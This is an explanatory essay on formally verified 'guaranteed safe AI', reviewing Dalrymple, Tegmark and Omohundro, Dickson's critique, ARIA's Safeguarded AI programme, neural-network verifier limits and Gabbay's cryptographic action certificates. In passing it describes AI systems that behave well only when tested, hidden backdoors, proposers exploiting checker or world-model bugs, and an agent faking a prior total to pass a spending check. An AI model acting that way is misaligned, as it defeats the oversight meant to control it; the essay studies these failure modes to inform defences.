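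Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that tests can't provide enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A network can contain a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger, and a deceptive system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

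"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc tests are at level 1, automated searches for failures are in the middle, and a sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. The paper considers level 9 sufficient for a formal proof, because people need to understand only the program that checks the proof, which can be a few hundred lines long. It suggests finding the proofs with an AI that is trained only on mathematics and computer science and interacts only with a theorem prover, so that the AI learns little about the outside world.

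*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes requiring proofs wherever an AI could do serious damage. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it, and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the design program, the chips in the data centre, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each run only with a proof of safety, which secure hardware would check before every action.

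Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even the most intelligent system can't prove a false theorem, and that checking a proof is reliable and takes little compute. The first claim is true of mathematics, but a proof checker is a program, and in 2026 people using AI models got Lean's kernel to accept several false proofs. So the argument also requires a checker that can withstand an intelligent adversary.

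### Can anyone write down what counts as harm?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can formally specify the harms that matter most. Whether a chatbot's answer is misinformation depends partly on what its reader does with it, just as a real photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Whether a DNA sequence is harmful depends on what it does in a human body.

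Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that a measurable substitute may fail. A substitute can match human judgement in ordinary cases but diverge from it once a powerful system optimises for the substitute. They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of the goal. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers another approach, but the specification is still missing. They also expect AI to help by proposing and criticising specifications and finding cases in which two drafts conflict.

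Their better reply is that many useful specifications are narrow. For example, a specification might require that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. A reader who commented on Dickson's essay calls it a straw man for this reason. Dickson argues that a proof about DNA would require simulating entire human bodies for years, but a machine that rejects listed sequences needs no such simulation.

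The commenter is only partly right, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose the broad version. One of their examples is an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound, which does require a model of how sequences cause disease. The narrow version is feasible, but a list of known pathogens can't include a virus that nobody has designed yet, and such new viruses are one of the main fears about AI in biology.

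### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to rule out internal faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. Biology is harder still. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

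Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can allow a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting everything. The proof then has to hold for every behaviour in the set, just as a proof about a physical system has to hold for every disturbance the model allows. For example, if a proof that a robot arm stays inside its cage holds whatever the people outside do, the proof doesn't need a model of those people.

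The method works for properties that can hold even in the worst case, but not for a chatbot's advice. Some readers could misuse even a harmless answer, so almost no useful answer could be proved safe for every possible reader. If the model of the reader instead allows only likely reactions, the guarantee depends on predicting people correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that models of human behaviour may have to trade off accuracy against interpretability.

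They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker, because a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen. The AI's knowledge may also be spread across its weights in a form that nobody can audit.

Another of their replies is to include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

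(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, this bound falls to 37% after a million steps, or less than 12 days for an agent that acts once a second. To keep the bound at 99% over the same number of steps, ε would have to be about one in a hundred million.

The value of ε must also hold for the actions the AI chooses. An AI that searches for plans the verifier will accept may favour plans that the world model gets wrong, much as a proposer rewarded for passing may exploit a bug in its checker. An error rate measured on ordinary behaviour may therefore be far lower than the rate on the plans the AI selects.

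### What happens when conditions change?

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply convincingly that current physics is extremely accurate for everyday conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. But laws, markets and people's habits change much faster than physical theories, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI itself to create situations nobody has seen before.

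One proposal is to monitor the system for signs that the world model is wrong, and to switch to a trusted backup if any appear. However, a monitor can't prevent harm that happens before any sensor registers a problem. Another option is to approve a system only for a limited time and shut it down unless somebody verifies it again. A shorter period is easier to verify, but an agent could cause no harm during an approved week and still schedule a harmful bank transfer for the following Monday. The proof must therefore show that the week ends in a state from which the backup can keep the system safe, which again requires an invariant.

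Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a proof describes the machine that is actually running. The machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and a person who uses a chatbot over the internet can't see what is running at the other end. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on secure hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention sensors that erase their secret keys if tampered with. These devices would also have to match their proofs.

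One of Dickson's predictions already looks wrong for software. Dickson expected AI to give major help against serious threats only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. In October 2026, Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries showed that AI can help secure software on a large scale. The proofs don't affect Dickson's argument about biology or misinformation, because Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs and doubted only that it would solve the problems of modelling and specification.

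The disagreement is partly about how much to promise. Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to guaranteed control of advanced AI, while Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio of methods. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) also favours a portfolio and likes formal verification, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

### ARIA's programme

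The most prominent attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that powerful AI can be useful when it acts only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs, and so to build agreement that such AI should be deployed only this way. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications among the intended uses.

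The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the work. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and this had turned out to be wrong.

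In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a statement of the programme's aims, new director Nora Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely". The programme now builds tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs, and applies them first to cybersecurity. ARIA is giving eight projects £22 million to test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Their subjects range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

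Cybersecurity suits the method because programs already have exact states and steps. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, software components with formal proofs withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Proofs also exist for software libraries, so software is the only one of the three targets that already has working examples on a practical scale.

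A formally verified sandbox could also limit what an advanced AI can do, even if nobody understands how its neural network works. For example, a proof could show that an agent can send data only through one monitored channel. It wouldn't show that the messages in that channel are harmless, or that nobody will follow bad advice in them.

ARIA said it changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, so its decision doesn't show that gatekeepers for physical systems are impossible. But it does mean that the broader proposal has had little practical testing. The modelling also seems to take a lot of work. To model the supply chain for medicines in one of ARIA's earlier projects, a team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

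Ammann also notes that as AI takes over more of the proof work, people have to trust mainly "the specs and surrounding assumptions". She lists as an open question how far the benefit depends on AI being aligned and reliable.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Proving a property of the network itself is the furthest from practical use. A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ linear pieces, and an exact check may have to consider them all. Bound propagation avoids most of this work, but its bounds become looser with more layers.

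How large a neural network a verifier can handle depends on the property being checked. The largest neural barrier certificate that Vertovec and colleagues verified had about 65,000 weights between its hidden layers. Verifiers can handle much larger networks when the property concerns only small changes to one input. The benchmarks of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, more than a thousand times as many.

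The range of inputs is an even greater obstacle than the number of weights. A robustness proof covers small changes to one picture, but a proof that a language model never gives instructions for making a weapon has to cover every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens. The proof would also need a definition of the forbidden texts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification could use another neural network to recognise concepts that are hard to define. The proof would then show that this second network never flags the model's output, which is a weaker claim than that no output is dangerous.

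Sasaki et al. (2026) distinguish VNN-COMP's open-loop tasks, which concern a network's inputs and outputs, from closed-loop tasks, in which the network's output changes the system and so affects its next input. A network that controls a machine also needs closed-loop checks, because safety over time is a closed-loop property. The closed-loop competition that Sasaki et al. describe had four tools in 2026.

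Tegmark and Omohundro propose to avoid the problem by having AI extract what a large network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which would be verified instead of the network. They consider the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy verification. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned it into a Python program, and the verifier Dafny then proved that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The code could be checked against an exact definition of addition, but most of what a language model has learned has no such definition.

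### Actions that carry their own proofs

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a way to check the actions of agents whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Each important action comes with a short cryptographic proof that it complies with an agreed policy:

1. The operator writes the policy as a logical formula.
2. A compiler turns the formula and the public details of the action into an equation between polynomials.
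3. The agent, or a program that works for it, produces a proof that the equation has a solution. The solution may include private data.
4. The receiving system checks the proof and rejects the action if the check fails.

The translation gives each condition a number, which is 0 if the condition is true and positive if it is false. The equation a = b becomes (a − b)². Two conditions joined by "and" are added, and two joined by "or" are multiplied. Suppose that a payment p may go only to account 17 or 23, and that the new total t′ must equal the old total t plus p. For a payment to account r, the number is

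(r − 17)²(r − 23)² + (t′ − t − p)².

A £40 payment to account 23 that raises the total from 950 to 990 gives 0, so it complies. The same payment to account 20 gives 9 × 9 = 81, so it doesn't comply. A separate range check adds 0 if the new total is within the 1,000 limit and 1 if it isn't.

For such a simple policy, the receiver could do the sum itself. A cryptographic proof is more useful when the calculation is long or the data are secret, because the receiver can check the proof without repeating the calculation or seeing the data. But if the old total is secret, the equation must tie it to a record that the agent can't change, such as a balance signed by the bank. Otherwise an agent that has already spent £990 could enter an old total of £0 and produce a valid proof for another £40.

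These proofs are also less certain than those of a proof assistant, because they rely on cryptographic assumptions and leave a small chance that a false claim passes. Gabbay adds that a certificate doesn't prove that the policy is wise or that the compiler is free of bugs.

Gabbay's scheme is still a proposal. A practical version needs a tested compiler, measurements of how much work it takes to produce the proofs, and ways to write and review policies. The nearest working examples are run-time shields like those of Zhu and colleagues, who tested them in simulation on systems whose state is a short list of numbers. Gabbay's agents would book flights, approve invoices and deploy code. For most such tasks, someone would first have to decide what the state includes and which states are bad.
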